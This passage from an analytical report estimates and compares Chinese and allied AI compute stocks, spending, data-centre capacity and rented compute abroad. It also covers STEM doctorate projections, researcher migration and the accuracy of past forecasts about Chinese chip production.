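| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
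| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Without rented compute, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.8 million H100 equivalents, close to Epoch AI's 2 million. The two estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI. A third figure, from a Chinese government speech, is 1,590 exaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit speeds, as Chinese official figures usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s.

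ChinaTalk also estimated China's compute from its workloads, and again arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It estimated that chatbots, company software, video generation and other uses would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. It assumed that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, so China would need 431,000 of them, plus 128,000 for training. ChinaTalk divided the sum by 20%, its guess at the share of all purchased chips that are working at any moment. Using 30% or 10% instead gives 1.9 million or 5.6 million.

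This second method supports the first less than the matching totals suggest. The 55% already accounts for idle chips, and dividing by 20% seems to account for them again. Training would keep about 34,000 chips busy on average over the year. Dividing only the roughly 271,000 running chips by 20% gives 1.4 million.

The Russian trade site ServerNews reports that IFP estimates China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including about 1 million rented abroad. That leaves 3.6 million in China, 1.6 million more than Epoch AI's figures imply for the end of 2025. Chinese factories account for about 1.1 million of the increase, so imports and smuggling would have to supply the other half million. Trade data support a number of that size. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026, at roughly $400,000 a server. If each server held eight Blackwell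 chips, the total would be about 550,000 H100-equivalents.

About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Crawford (2026) in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*. Beijing has let several large internet companies take roughly 10,000 each but has not approved large-scale imports. Importing the whole stockpile would raise the compute in China by about a sixth.

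### Checking a forecast from 2025

In 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027, even with continued smuggling and growing Chinese production.

The American part of the forecast has held up well. Its figure of 75% is close to the 72% in Epoch AI's count by location, and Yam News reports that the American share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026.

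The forecast for China's share now looks too high. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China would have been 14% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. That is close to the forecast, but only if rented compute is included. The world total has since grown much faster than China's. Purchases in 2026 come to about 30 million if sales grew by a factor of 2.5, as they have since 2024, or about 40 million if buyers take everything the allies produce. The world's stock would then be 50 to 60 million at the end of the year. IFP's figure of 4.6 million for China would be 8% or 9% of that stock, and the compute located inside China would be 6% or 7%.

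AI Futures Project also argued that national totals matter less than how much compute one project can use. It expected China to start concentrating its chips in 2026 until a single national project had two thirds of them, while American companies kept competing with one another. No project on that scale is visible yet. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to examine one of China's largest AI data centres. The site can power up to 286 megawatts of computing equipment and has about 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. A national project could still combine several sites.

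### Spending, and what a dollar buys

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their budgets therefore largely determine the allied total. In 2025 Microsoft's capital spending was about $110 billion, Google's $90 billion, Meta's $72 billion and Oracle's $35 billion. *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), a memo by the investment firm Tomales Bay Capital, puts the four largest companies' spending at about $725 billion in 2026, up 77%, which implies about $410 billion in 2025. For 2027, a ServerNews headline gives a forecast of more than $1.5 trillion for the large cloud companies. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

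Spending by the other allies is much smaller. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects meant to give countries outside the United States their own AI capacity. These projects provided 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, or about $30 billion. Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main locations.

China's published figures are mostly plans. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that the industry ministry is aiming for 9,800 exaflops of AI compute by 2030 and plans $532 billion of investment over five years. That averages about $106 billion a year, roughly a seventh of what the four American companies are spending in 2026. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a separate draft plan to spend $295 billion on a national data center network by 2028,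 with 80% Chinese-made chips. The two plans may overlap, so adding them could count the same money twice. Alibaba pledged in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, half of what Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

Chinese buyers also get less computing power for their money. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips costs less than $50,000 per chip, including networking. Each chip equals about 2.5 H100s, so the price is under $20,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $40,000 for Huawei's 950DT, based on Epoch AI's guess at its price. At these prices, a billion dollars buys about 25,000 H100-equivalents in China and at least 50,000 in allied countries. In 2025, AI Futures Project estimated that export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, so the price gap may have grown.

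The penalty nearly disappears for work that depends on memory speed. Huawei's 950DT reads memory about 1.2 times as fast as an H100, and Nvidia's GB200 about 2.4 times as fast, so matching an H100's memory speed costs about $17,000 with Huawei and up to $21,000 with Nvidia. Huawei's figure probably leaves out servers and networking, and including them would bring the two costs closer together.

The ministry's target gives a rough check on the dollar cost. At 16-bit precision, 9,800 exaflops is about 9.9 million H100-equivalents, or 8.3 million more than the official figure for 2025. Spending $532 billion on that increase works out at about $64,000 per H100-equivalent, presumably including buildings and power. The target is modest, since China's stock would need to grow by less than 30% a year from IFP's 2026 figure to reach it. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei alone makes more than the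 target amount in 2030.

Extra money would not necessarily buy China more compute in the next few years. Hart reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. At Epoch AI's price, these chips would cost about $3.2 billion, a small part of either national plan, but they equal half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. James also warns that Chinese chip production could limit the plan for a national network.

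### Allied data centres outside the United States

Europe 2031 lists existing and announced European AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. They add up to about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031. France would have 37% of the 2031 total, and Germany and Norway 9% each. Excluding Norway, the EU and the UK would have about 19 gigawatts. Companies have also announced gigawatt-scale projects totalling 4 gigawatts in South Korea and 3.6 gigawatts in Canada, and sites of several hundred megawatts in Japan and Australia.

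If everything opened on time, these countries would have at least 27 gigawatts in 2031. Europe 2031 projects about 370 gigawatts worldwide, with a little under 70% in the United States and 15% in China. Adding the other allies' capacity to the American total would increase it by about a tenth and raise its ratio to China's from about 4.6 to 5. Delays and cancellations would reduce this increase.

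Building more data centres in Europe would not add much to the allies' total computing power, because the supply of chips limits how much anyone can install. In the more ambitious scenario in *Europe 2031*, Europe's share of installed computing power rises from about 5% to 15% in 2031. Nine percentage points of that increase come from the United States' share and only about 1.5 from China's. European governments have other reasons to want the data centres, such as making it harder for foreign suppliers to cut off their access to AI.

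Europe and Asia have many ordinary data centres. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in the United States at the end of 2026, more than 24 in China, about 15 in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, and about 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. They note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15, so its total data-centre capacity is a poor basis for estimating its AI compute.

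Gulf sites are hard to assign to either side. Europe 2031 lists 5 gigawatts of announced projects in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, together about 2% of its forecast world total for 2031. The Emirati company G42 is building the first part of the largest site, in Abu Dhabi, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Counting all 8.5 gigawatts as American would raise the American total by about 3%. The host governments could still restrict access, and war could damage or delay the sites. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably would not derail the wider expansion.

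### Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad

The best estimates for 2026 put the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad at about 1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk reached this figure by adding up known and reported clusters, the most important being ByteDance's with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and then allowing for unreported ones. IFP gives the same figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to about 9 million, but favours the low end if press reports are accurate. The high end is hard to rule out because cloud companies do not disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers.

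At the end of 2025, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents of installed computing power, and the rest of the world had about 18 million, or 9 times as much. Counting by user rather than by location shifts about 1 million to China, making the totals 3 million and 17 million and lowering the ratio to 5.7.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this compute for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. These delays seem unlikely to be a serious obstacle, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data inside the data centre. One reader suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad matter more than the delays.

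In October 2026, IFP forecast that rented compute would grow to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, out of a total of 8.8 million available to China. The following month, the United States restricted such rentals. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused related loans. IFP's rental forecast now looks too high unless the United States grants many licences. Nanos and colleagues say Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

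Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares two policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute through the large American cloud providers. In the other, it enforces limits on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The paper's ratios divide the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese companies.

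| Policy | 2027 | 2030, Chinese chip production grows strongly | 2030, it grows weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 5 | 17 |

The ratio falls after 2027 in three of the four cases. But if it fell from 7 to 3 while American compute doubled, the absolute gap would still grow by more than half. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy between the two.

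Europe 2031's forecast for 2031 looks more favourable to China than Rhodium Group's middle cases, mainly because it is in gigawatts. China now has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute measured by power but only 5% measured in H100-equivalents, so its hardware does about 40% as much computing per watt as everyone else's. If that ratio held in 2031, China's 15% share by power would be less than 7% by computing, and the American lead would be about 11 times instead of 4.6. The lead would be smaller than that if Chinese chips became more efficient relative to Nvidia's.

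### What could end the growth in allied spending

The largest American companies can pay for much of their construction with profits from other businesses, but smaller cloud companies cannot. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, had revenue of $5.1 billion in 2025 and plans to spend $30 billion to $35 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. It has to raise most of that from lenders and investors, so its expansion could stop within months if they became cautious. Oracle's capital spending rose from $11 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025.

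Weak returns would affect the larger companies too. Their spending from 2025 to 2027 comes to about $2.6 trillion if the 2027 forecast is right. If 60% of that goes to equipment that lasts five years and the rest to buildings that last twenty, the companies would need to earn about $370 billion a year to recover the cost, before paying for electricity and staff or making any profit. They could keep building for a while without earning that much, but shareholders would probably object long before the equipment wore out.

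A fall in the value of AI companies would affect data centres by reducing what those companies can spend on rent. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave. OpenAI and Anthropic might be unable to keep their contracts if investors stopped funding them. The direct effect on the existing stock would be limited, since Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025. New orders would be affected more, because cloud companies build partly for the growth these customers expect, and OpenAI is already Oracle's largest cloud customer.

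Chinese companies have even less AI revenue to justify their spending. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But state plans support part of China's investment, and chip supply limits it more than funding does. A worldwide fall in AI valuations would therefore probably reduce allied purchases more than Chinese ones.

Even a severe slump in investment would take years to remove the allied lead. Suppose the world outside China has 51 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, after adding 35 million during the year, and China has IFP's 3.6 million. IFP expects China to have 6 million in 2027. If purchases elsewhere doubled that year, the rest of the world's total would rise from 14 times China's to about 20 times. If they halved, it would fall to about 11 times. A slump lasting into the early 2030s would do more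 damage, because companies would not replace all the chips bought in 2026 and 2027 as they wore out. It would also leave cloud companies with idle chips and a strong incentive to lobby for permission to rent them to Chinese customers.

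## Science and engineering graduates and AI researchers

China trains more scientists and engineers than the United States, but fewer than the allied countries combined. The allied lead could disappear in the early 2030s, because Chinese universities have raised their yearly intake of doctoral students by almost three quarters since 2020. It is harder to forecast how much this will help China in AI, because only some of these graduates will work on AI, and those who do will need chips for their experiments.

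### A projection from 2021 and its outcome

The best-known forecast is *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It projected that by 2025 Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 doctorates a year in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), and American universities about 40,000, about 23,000 of them to domestic students.

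The projection for China is based on enrolments. China's education ministry publishes the number of students who start doctorates each year, and for every 100 STEM entrants there had been about 93 STEM graduates six years later. In 2019, 83,134 students started, which gives about 77,000 graduates in 2025. The United States has no equivalent official count of entrants, so CSET assumed that American graduations would grow by 2.85% a year, the average growth rate of new enrolments.

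| STEM doctorates | CSET projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| China 2022, without health sciences | 43,140 | 50,970 |
| United States 2022, without health sciences | 33,020 | 33,820 |
| China 2025, with health sciences | 77,179 | about 89,000 (estimate) |

The 2022 outcomes come from *America's Innovation Future Is at Risk Without STEM Growth*, an article by ITIF, an American technology think tank. Its American series differs slightly from CSET's, so the small error in the American projection may reflect different definitions. The 2025 figure for China is an estimate because the ministry's *2025年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026) gives only a total for all fields, 112,900. Niu and Xiao (2025), in *What Drives the Transformation?*, found that 79% of China's doctorates in 2022 were in science, engineering, medicine and agriculture, the fields that CSET counts. The same share of the 2025 total is 89,000,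 about 15% more than CSET projected. If American output was near the projected 40,000, China awarded about 2.2 times as many.

CSET's six-year lag was probably too long. Zwetsloot and colleagues had warned that most Chinese students finish in three to five years. The lag made little difference while intake grew slowly, but from 2017 intake grew by about 10% a year, and the extra students graduated sooner than the method assumed. The totals for all fields also suggest that the lag was too long. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *2020-2021学年初全国各级各类学历教育学生情况* (2021) records 116,047 entrants in 2020. Applying CSET's ratio to them gives 108,000 graduates in 2026, fewer than China had in 2025.

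The same method can extend the forecast to about 2031. *China's Graduate Student Enrollment Surged 62% in Past Six Years* (Zhang, 2024) reports that China admitted 153,300 doctoral students in 2023. It admitted 201,600 in 2025. At CSET's ratio, the 2025 entrants would earn about 187,000 doctorates in 2031. If students instead take five years and 97% as many graduate as entered, which fits the number of doctorates awarded in 2025, they would earn 196,000 in 2030. Either way, China would award about 150,000 STEM doctorates a year, more than three times as many as the United States would if the American number kept growing at 2.85% a year.

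Completion rates could fall after such rapid growth. A weak job market may also have contributed to the expansion. Academics quoted in Times Higher Education's *China's PhD expansion 'delays' graduate employment challenges* (2024) warned that more graduates could struggle to find work.

### Adding the other allies

The US National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026) reports that China awarded 53,400 doctorates in science and engineering in 2022 and the United States awarded 44,700. The United Kingdom awarded 16,000, Germany 14,000, France 10,400, South Korea 8,600 and Japan 6,500. Together, the United States and these five allies awarded about 100,000, nearly twice as many as China.

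Canada, Australia, Taiwan and the rest of the EU would raise the allied total further. Assuming they added a quarter, it would be about 125,000, or 2.3 times China's. China's 2025 intake implies between 114,000 and 119,000 doctorates in 2030 or 2031, on the Board's definition. That would be more than the six countries awarded in 2022, but slightly fewer than the assumed total for all the allies. The allies would keep a clearer lead if their numbers also grew.

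The comparison with the United States depends heavily on which fields are counted. CSET's main count includes the health sciences and gives China 1.9 times the American number in 2025. Leaving them out lowers the ratio to 1.7, and also adding the social sciences, which are much more popular in America, lowers it to 1.2. The Board includes psychology and the social sciences but leaves out health, so its figures are more favourable to the allies than CSET's main count.

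Countries also differ in what they count as a doctorate. CSET left out American professional degrees such as the MD, but China's figures for medicine mix research doctorates with clinical ones and include traditional Chinese medicine. China also awards professional doctorates, which emphasise practical work over original research. If professional doctorates account for much of the recent growth, the number of new researchers is rising more slowly than the number of doctorates.

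### Births and enrolment

Times Higher Education's *Ten years to prepare for demographic cliff edge, China warned* reports that China's births halved between 2016 and 2022. They have since fallen further, to 7.92 million in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The decline will start to reach universities after 2034, when children born in 2016 turn 18. Those children would typically finish a first degree around 2039 and could finish a doctorate in the mid-2040s, so nearly everyone who will earn a Chinese doctorate in the 2030s was born before the decline began.

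Until then, the number of young adults will grow. Caixin's *China's Shifting Demographics Set to Reshape College Admissions* (2026) reports a forecast from Renmin University that the population aged 18 to 22 will rise from 79.4 million in 2025 to 91.3 million in 2034. It would then fall by 31% between 2035 and 2040, to about 63 million.

In the past, rising enrolment more than made up for falling births. Asia Times (2023) calculates that China's college graduates amounted to 6% of their age group at the turn of the century and 63% in 2023. Enrolment now has much less room to rise, since in 2025 the total, including older students, was already equal to 61.3% of the college-age population. ITA's *Newsletter Education* (2026) gives the government's target for 2035 as 65%.

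| | 2025 | 2034 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population aged 18–22 | 79 million | 91 million | 63 million |
| Enrolment rate | 61% | 65% (assumed) | 65% (assumed) |
| Students | 49 million | 59 million | 41 million |

Keeping 49 million students in 2040 would require an enrolment rate of 77%, and keeping 59 million would require 94%. Other forecasts put the peak at a similar date. China's education minister expects it in 2032, according to Asia News Network's *China's primary school population peaks, middle school to follow* (2025). The study covered by Times Higher Education allows for 70 million students in 2035 and 42 million in 2050. The 2050 figure looks high. If births stayed at their 2025 level, China would have only about 40 million people aged 18 to 22 that year, so reaching 42 million would require older students even if everyone in that age group enrolled.

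A shift towards technical subjects would help a little. The share of doctorates in science, engineering, medicine and agriculture rose from 72% in 2012 to 79% in 2022, and engineering's share rose from 37% to 38%. If students at all levels moved towards these fields at the same pace for another decade, the number of STEM students would be about 8% higher. Together with the planned rise in enrolment, this would offset about two years of the decline after 2035.

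Falling births affect the number of doctorates much less than the number of bachelor's degrees. China's doctoral intake in 2025 was equal to only about 4% of that year's bachelor's graduates, so the government could keep intake constant by admitting a larger share of graduates. That might mean accepting weaker candidates, but the number of places and the funding for them will probably matter more than births until well into the 2040s.

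Birth cohorts are shrinking in allied countries too. American births fell by about a sixth between 2007 and 2023, and South Korea's fell by almost half between 2015 and 2023. Japan and South Korea recruit students abroad to fill the gap, but QS's *When universities run out of students* notes that they have relied heavily on China, where the pool of students is also beginning to shrink. Births are an even weaker guide to America's supply of AI specialists, because foreigners on temporary visas earned more than half of the country's doctorates in computing, engineering and mathematics in 2024, according to NCSES, the American government's statistical agency for science.

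### Where researchers go

Many Chinese scientists and engineers have gone to the United States. Chinese citizens on temporary visas earned about 23,300 American science and engineering doctorates between 2020 and 2023, or about 5,800 a year. The National Science Board reports that 83% of those who graduated between 2017 and 2019 still lived in the United States in 2023, as did 85% of those who graduated between 2012 and 2014. At the 83% rate, the United States keeps about 4,800 Chinese graduates a year, or 9% of the number who earn such doctorates in China. If they all went home, China would have about 1.5 times as many new doctorate holders as the United States, up from 1.2 times.

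Migration matters even more among leading AI researchers. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Among the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there, while 42% worked in the United States. So at least two fifths of those with a first degree from China must have been working abroad. The share working in China had risen from 11% in 2019.

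The share of Chinese citizens earning American doctorates who planned to stay in America fell slightly, from 83% of those who graduated between 2012 and 2015 to 79% of those who graduated between 2020 and 2023. Among Indians, the share rose from 86% to 88%. These surveys predate 2025, when the Trump administration cut research funding and revoked some foreign researchers' visas.

The first effects have appeared in enrolment. FASEB's *Washington Update*, from a federation of American biology societies, reports that international enrolment in science and engineering fell by 9% between 2024 and 2025. Most of the fall came from a 24% drop in master's students from India, so it is weak evidence about doctoral enrolment. If foreign doctoral intake also fell by 9%, and foreigners would otherwise have earned 39% of American science and engineering doctorates, the number of doctorates would fall by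 about 3.5%, or 1,600 a year. Most of the loss would come around 2030, when those students would have graduated.

Established researchers could leave sooner. ITIF cites a poll by the journal *Nature* in which 75% of researchers in the United States said they were considering moving abroad. Many of them may never move, and a voluntary poll probably attracted people who were unhappy. Moves to allied countries such as the United Kingdom or Canada also wouldn't reduce the total number of researchers on the allied side.

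International students have already begun to spread out beyond the United States. Between 2017 and 2023, their number fell by 3% there but rose by 72% in the United Kingdom and 85% in Canada. China hosted about 201,000 in 2023, fewer than in 2020. In the long run, the allies could lose more from China's falling births. Times Higher Education's *Collapse in Chinese student numbers 'highly likely' by 2040* forecasts a decline that would leave fewer Chinese graduates to recruit, whatever American visa policy is by then.

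### Why doctorates are a weak measure of AI research

Two countries that award the same number of doctorates can have very different capacities for AI research. In 2019, 1,987 of the 33,759 American STEM doctorates, or 6%, were in computer science. China's statistics count computing as part of engineering, so they don't allow the same comparison. NCSES's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026) reports that American computing doctorates grew by 50% between 2014 and 2024, while computing master's degrees more than tripled. A forecast based on all STEM doctorates would miss most of this growth.

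Quality is harder to compare. Zwetsloot and colleagues found that about 45% of Chinese doctorates came from the country's most elite universities, and that universities run by the central government accounted for about 65% of the growth in intake between 2015 and 2019. This is good evidence that weak universities did not produce most of the increase, at least up to 2019. The quality of the much larger expansion since then is less certain. Niu and Xiao list insufficient accountability for supervisors and underdeveloped courses among the remaining problems.

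Many graduates do not become researchers. A Peking University study cited by CSET found that about two thirds of Chinese doctoral graduates in private companies had jobs that did not involve research and development. In the United States, fewer than half of people with doctorates do research and development.

By comparison, very few people design the most advanced AI models. AI Futures Project names Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, both formerly of OpenAI, as examples of the best researchers. Radford has no doctorate, and Sutskever was born in Russia, grew up in Israel and studied in Canada, so neither would appear in a count of American doctorates. A few dozen such researchers changing employers could matter more than several thousand extra graduates.

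### People against compute

AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that even a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would hardly affect the AI race, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. It modelled an extreme case in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce a thousandfold, with each new worker as good as the best humans, and found that progress became only 25 times faster. It also noted that OpenAI spent six times as much on compute as on staff, which suggests that the company valued compute more.

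A simple formula shows what these figures imply for smaller advantages:

research speed = people^a × compute^(1−a)

The exponent *a* is the weight of people relative to compute. If a thousandfold increase in people makes research 25 times faster, *a* is ln 25 ÷ ln 1000, or about 0.47, and four times as many people would make research 1.9 times as fast. But the modelled workers were also better than today's average researcher. If each was worth ten average researchers, the effective increase was ten thousandfold and *a* falls to 0.35. Basing *a* on OpenAI's spending instead gives one seventh, or 0.14.

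The last column below assumes that China has four times as many researchers as the rest of the world, but that the rest of the world has 5.7 times as much compute as China. This was the ratio at the end of 2025 when compute is counted by user.

| Basis for the weight of people | a | Speed with 2× people | Speed with 4× people | Remaining lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold workforce, 25× speed | 0.47 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
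| Same, with each worker worth ten | 0.35 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's spending | 0.14 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

AI Futures Project is therefore right that such an advantage in people would not overcome the compute gap, though in the first row it nearly does. The last row probably gives people too little weight, because OpenAI also uses compute to serve customers. The formula may also understate the value of people, since compute should limit the gains from a thousandfold increase in people much more than the gains from a doubling. If so, *a* would be higher for small changes than for large ones.

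However, the assumption about people overstates China's likely advantage. In 2022 the six largest allied producers awarded nearly twice as many science and engineering doctorates as China, which is on course for rough parity with them around 2030. China is not on course for a fourfold advantage over the allies as a whole. It could plausibly award three times as many new STEM doctorates as the United States alone, but the existing workforce would take decades to reach that ratio.

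AI Futures Project also argues that neither side can gain much from better ideas, because research secrets leak through published papers, hiring and the study of rivals' models. If so, the allied side's extra compute is also worth less for research, because China can copy some of the resulting discoveries. The extra compute would still give the allied side an advantage in training and running models, because China can't get more chips by copying ideas.

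DeepSeek is the usual example of talent making up for scarce compute. Its R1 model performed remarkably well for its price. Early reports put the training cost at $6 million, but AI Futures Project considers $1.6 billion closer to the real cost and notes that DeepSeek bought many chips before export controls tightened. DeepSeek's researchers still achieved a lot with much less compute than their American rivals, which supports giving talent substantial weight in forecasts while still treating chips as important.

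As AI systems do more of the research, extra graduates should add proportionally less to a country's research workforce. Suppose a country has 10,000 human researchers and AI systems that do the work of another 90,000. Doubling the number of humans would increase its research workforce by 10%, while doubling its compute could increase it by 90%, because the country could run twice as many AI researchers. The allied lead in chips would then also give the allies a lead in research labour.

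The opposite could happen if some tasks still need people. If AI systems wrote all the code but humans had to choose the experiments and check the results, a shortage of good human researchers would slow all the other work. Additional graduates would then be more valuable than before, until AI systems learned to do those tasks too.

### Engineers for chip factories

If compute limits AI research, China's engineering graduates become more important, because the country needs them to produce its own compute. Raising the yield of its advanced chip factories from 50% to 75%, as Goldman Sachs expects between 2030 and 2035, would give it 50% more working chips from the same number of wafers. Engineers raise yields by finding the causes of defects over thousands of wafers. They also have to develop lithography machines and HBM, and keep imported tools running if foreign servicing stops.

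China awarded nearly 2 million first degrees in science and engineering in 2020, while the United States awarded just under 900,000, according to ITIF. But new graduates cannot quickly replace people who have spent years running a production line. An executive at the state-owned chipmaker Chongqing Xinlian named keeping skilled staff as a main constraint on expanding Chinese factories, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders admit the country lags five to ten years*. China's prototype EUV machine depended on former ASML engineers as well as about 100 recent graduates.

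The allies are also short of skilled workers. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics projected that the American chip industry would add about 115,000 jobs by 2030 and might fail to fill 67,000 of them. That year TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory to 2025, blaming a lack of skilled workers, though production started in late 2024. TSMC can send experienced staff from Taiwan, but it also needs them for its new factories there.

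The fall in births will affect chip factories sooner than AI laboratories, because the factories hire many technicians and engineers without doctorates. In China, the smaller cohorts will start leaving university in the late 2030s, after most of the factory expansion that Goldman forecasts. South Korea's shrinking cohorts will reach working age at about the same time, and its factories make most of the HBM in allied processors.

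## Which assumptions decide the outcome

Official targets for Chinese technology have often been far too high, while outside experts have underestimated what Chinese engineers could do with older machines and how fast an industry could grow once its products became cheap.

### The record of past forecasts

In its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, Beijing set a goal of meeting 70% of China's chip demand from domestic production by 2025. IC Insights' *China Forecast to Fall Far Short of its “Made in China 2025”* (2021) predicted 19.4%. TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025), a later edition of the same market study, expected production of $33.6 billion in a market of $183 billion, or 18.4%. That count includes foreign-owned factories in China. Li (2026), in *Where has China’s push for chip self-reliance taken it?*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that Chinese suppliers alone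 met about 14% of demand by value in 2024.

Officials set the 70% goal to direct money and effort, and anyone who used it as a forecast would have overestimated Chinese production nearly fourfold. The industry's newer goal of 80% by 2030 may be similarly unreliable as a forecast, since Goldman expected only about 37% by value that year.

IC Insights did less well at predicting technology. In 2020, it thought Chinese companies would need decades to become competitive in chips other than memory, partly because they were finding it harder to buy advanced equipment. Three years later, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, judged the processor about equal to Qualcomm phone chips that were one or two years old. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that SMIC used DUV machines stockpiled from ASML before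 the restrictions took effect. This workaround was already known, but people who were surprised by the processor had underrated it.

The 2023 article by Patel and colleagues also shows how easily a correction can go too far. They calculated that 30,000 wafers a month at a 50% yield could supply more than 10 million dies the size of Nvidia's H100 each year. Huawei's 800,000 processors of 2025 contained at most 1.6 million large dies, many of them from TSMC. The calculation was of what a factory could produce and not quite a forecast, but the assumed yield was optimistic even on the article's own evidence. A rumoured 0.14 defects per square centimetre, which the article reported, would give a yield of about 33% on an 800-square-millimetre chip. Patel and colleagues also treated HBM as no obstacle because the equipment for making it was still unrestricted, but HBM then became the main limit.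 Counting one component and assuming there will be enough of the others is probably the most common way to overestimate Chinese AI chip production.

Some estimates of Chinese quantities have been too low, including CSET's projection of doctorates and McGuire's median case for Huawei's output in 2025. McGuire's conclusion about Nvidia's lead still held because he had also tested it against a higher estimate.

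The largest underestimates were for solar power and electric cars. Through the 2010s, the IEA's main scenarios projected that yearly solar installations worldwide would level off, but installations kept growing. China pledged in December 2020 to have more than 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030 and reached that level in mid-2024. It also planned for electric cars to make up about 20% of new car sales in 2025, and passed that share in 2022. Mischer's *Made in China 2025* reports that Chinese companies now hold 80% of the world market for solar panels and 90% of their home market for electric and hybrid cars. Forecasters had projected steady additions, but in these industries more production lowered costs, and lower costs brought in more buyers.

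Advanced chips are only partly like solar panels. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* found that Chinese companies advanced fastest in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large home market (often with state support), or had no established world leader. AI processors meet the first two conditions, but chips, memory and lithography all have firmly established leaders. Industrial robots may be a closer comparison, because foreign firms led that industry too. Mischer puts Chinese firms' share of China's robot market at 48% in 2024, against a target of 70% for 2025.

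Announcements about lithography also have a poor record. Tom's Hardware describes reports from March 2025, never confirmed by a primary source, that Huawei would begin trial production of EUV machines that year and mass production in 2026. A Korean lithography specialist told Jo that he had not yet heard of mass production with a DUV machine that China publicised years ago.

Chip factories in the United States have also fallen behind schedule. Intel said in 2022 that its first Ohio factory would start production in 2025, but now expects it to start in 2030 or 2031. Samsung planned to open its factory in Taylor, Texas, in the second half of 2024 and is still building it. TSMC's second Arizona factory has slipped from 2026 to the third quarter of 2027. TSMC had customers waiting for its chips, while Intel and Samsung had too few orders to hurry. An announced opening date is therefore best treated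 as the earliest likely one, especially if the company lacks firm orders.

### When chip output would reach parity

The parity formula shows how much these errors could matter. In Epoch AI's model, if Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM, Nvidia's lead in yearly output falls from about 200 times in 2026 to 100 times in 2028. For the lead to halve every two years, Huawei's yearly growth factor has to be 1.414 times Nvidia's. If that continued,

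t = ln 200 / ln 1.414 = 5.30 / 0.346 = 15.3 years

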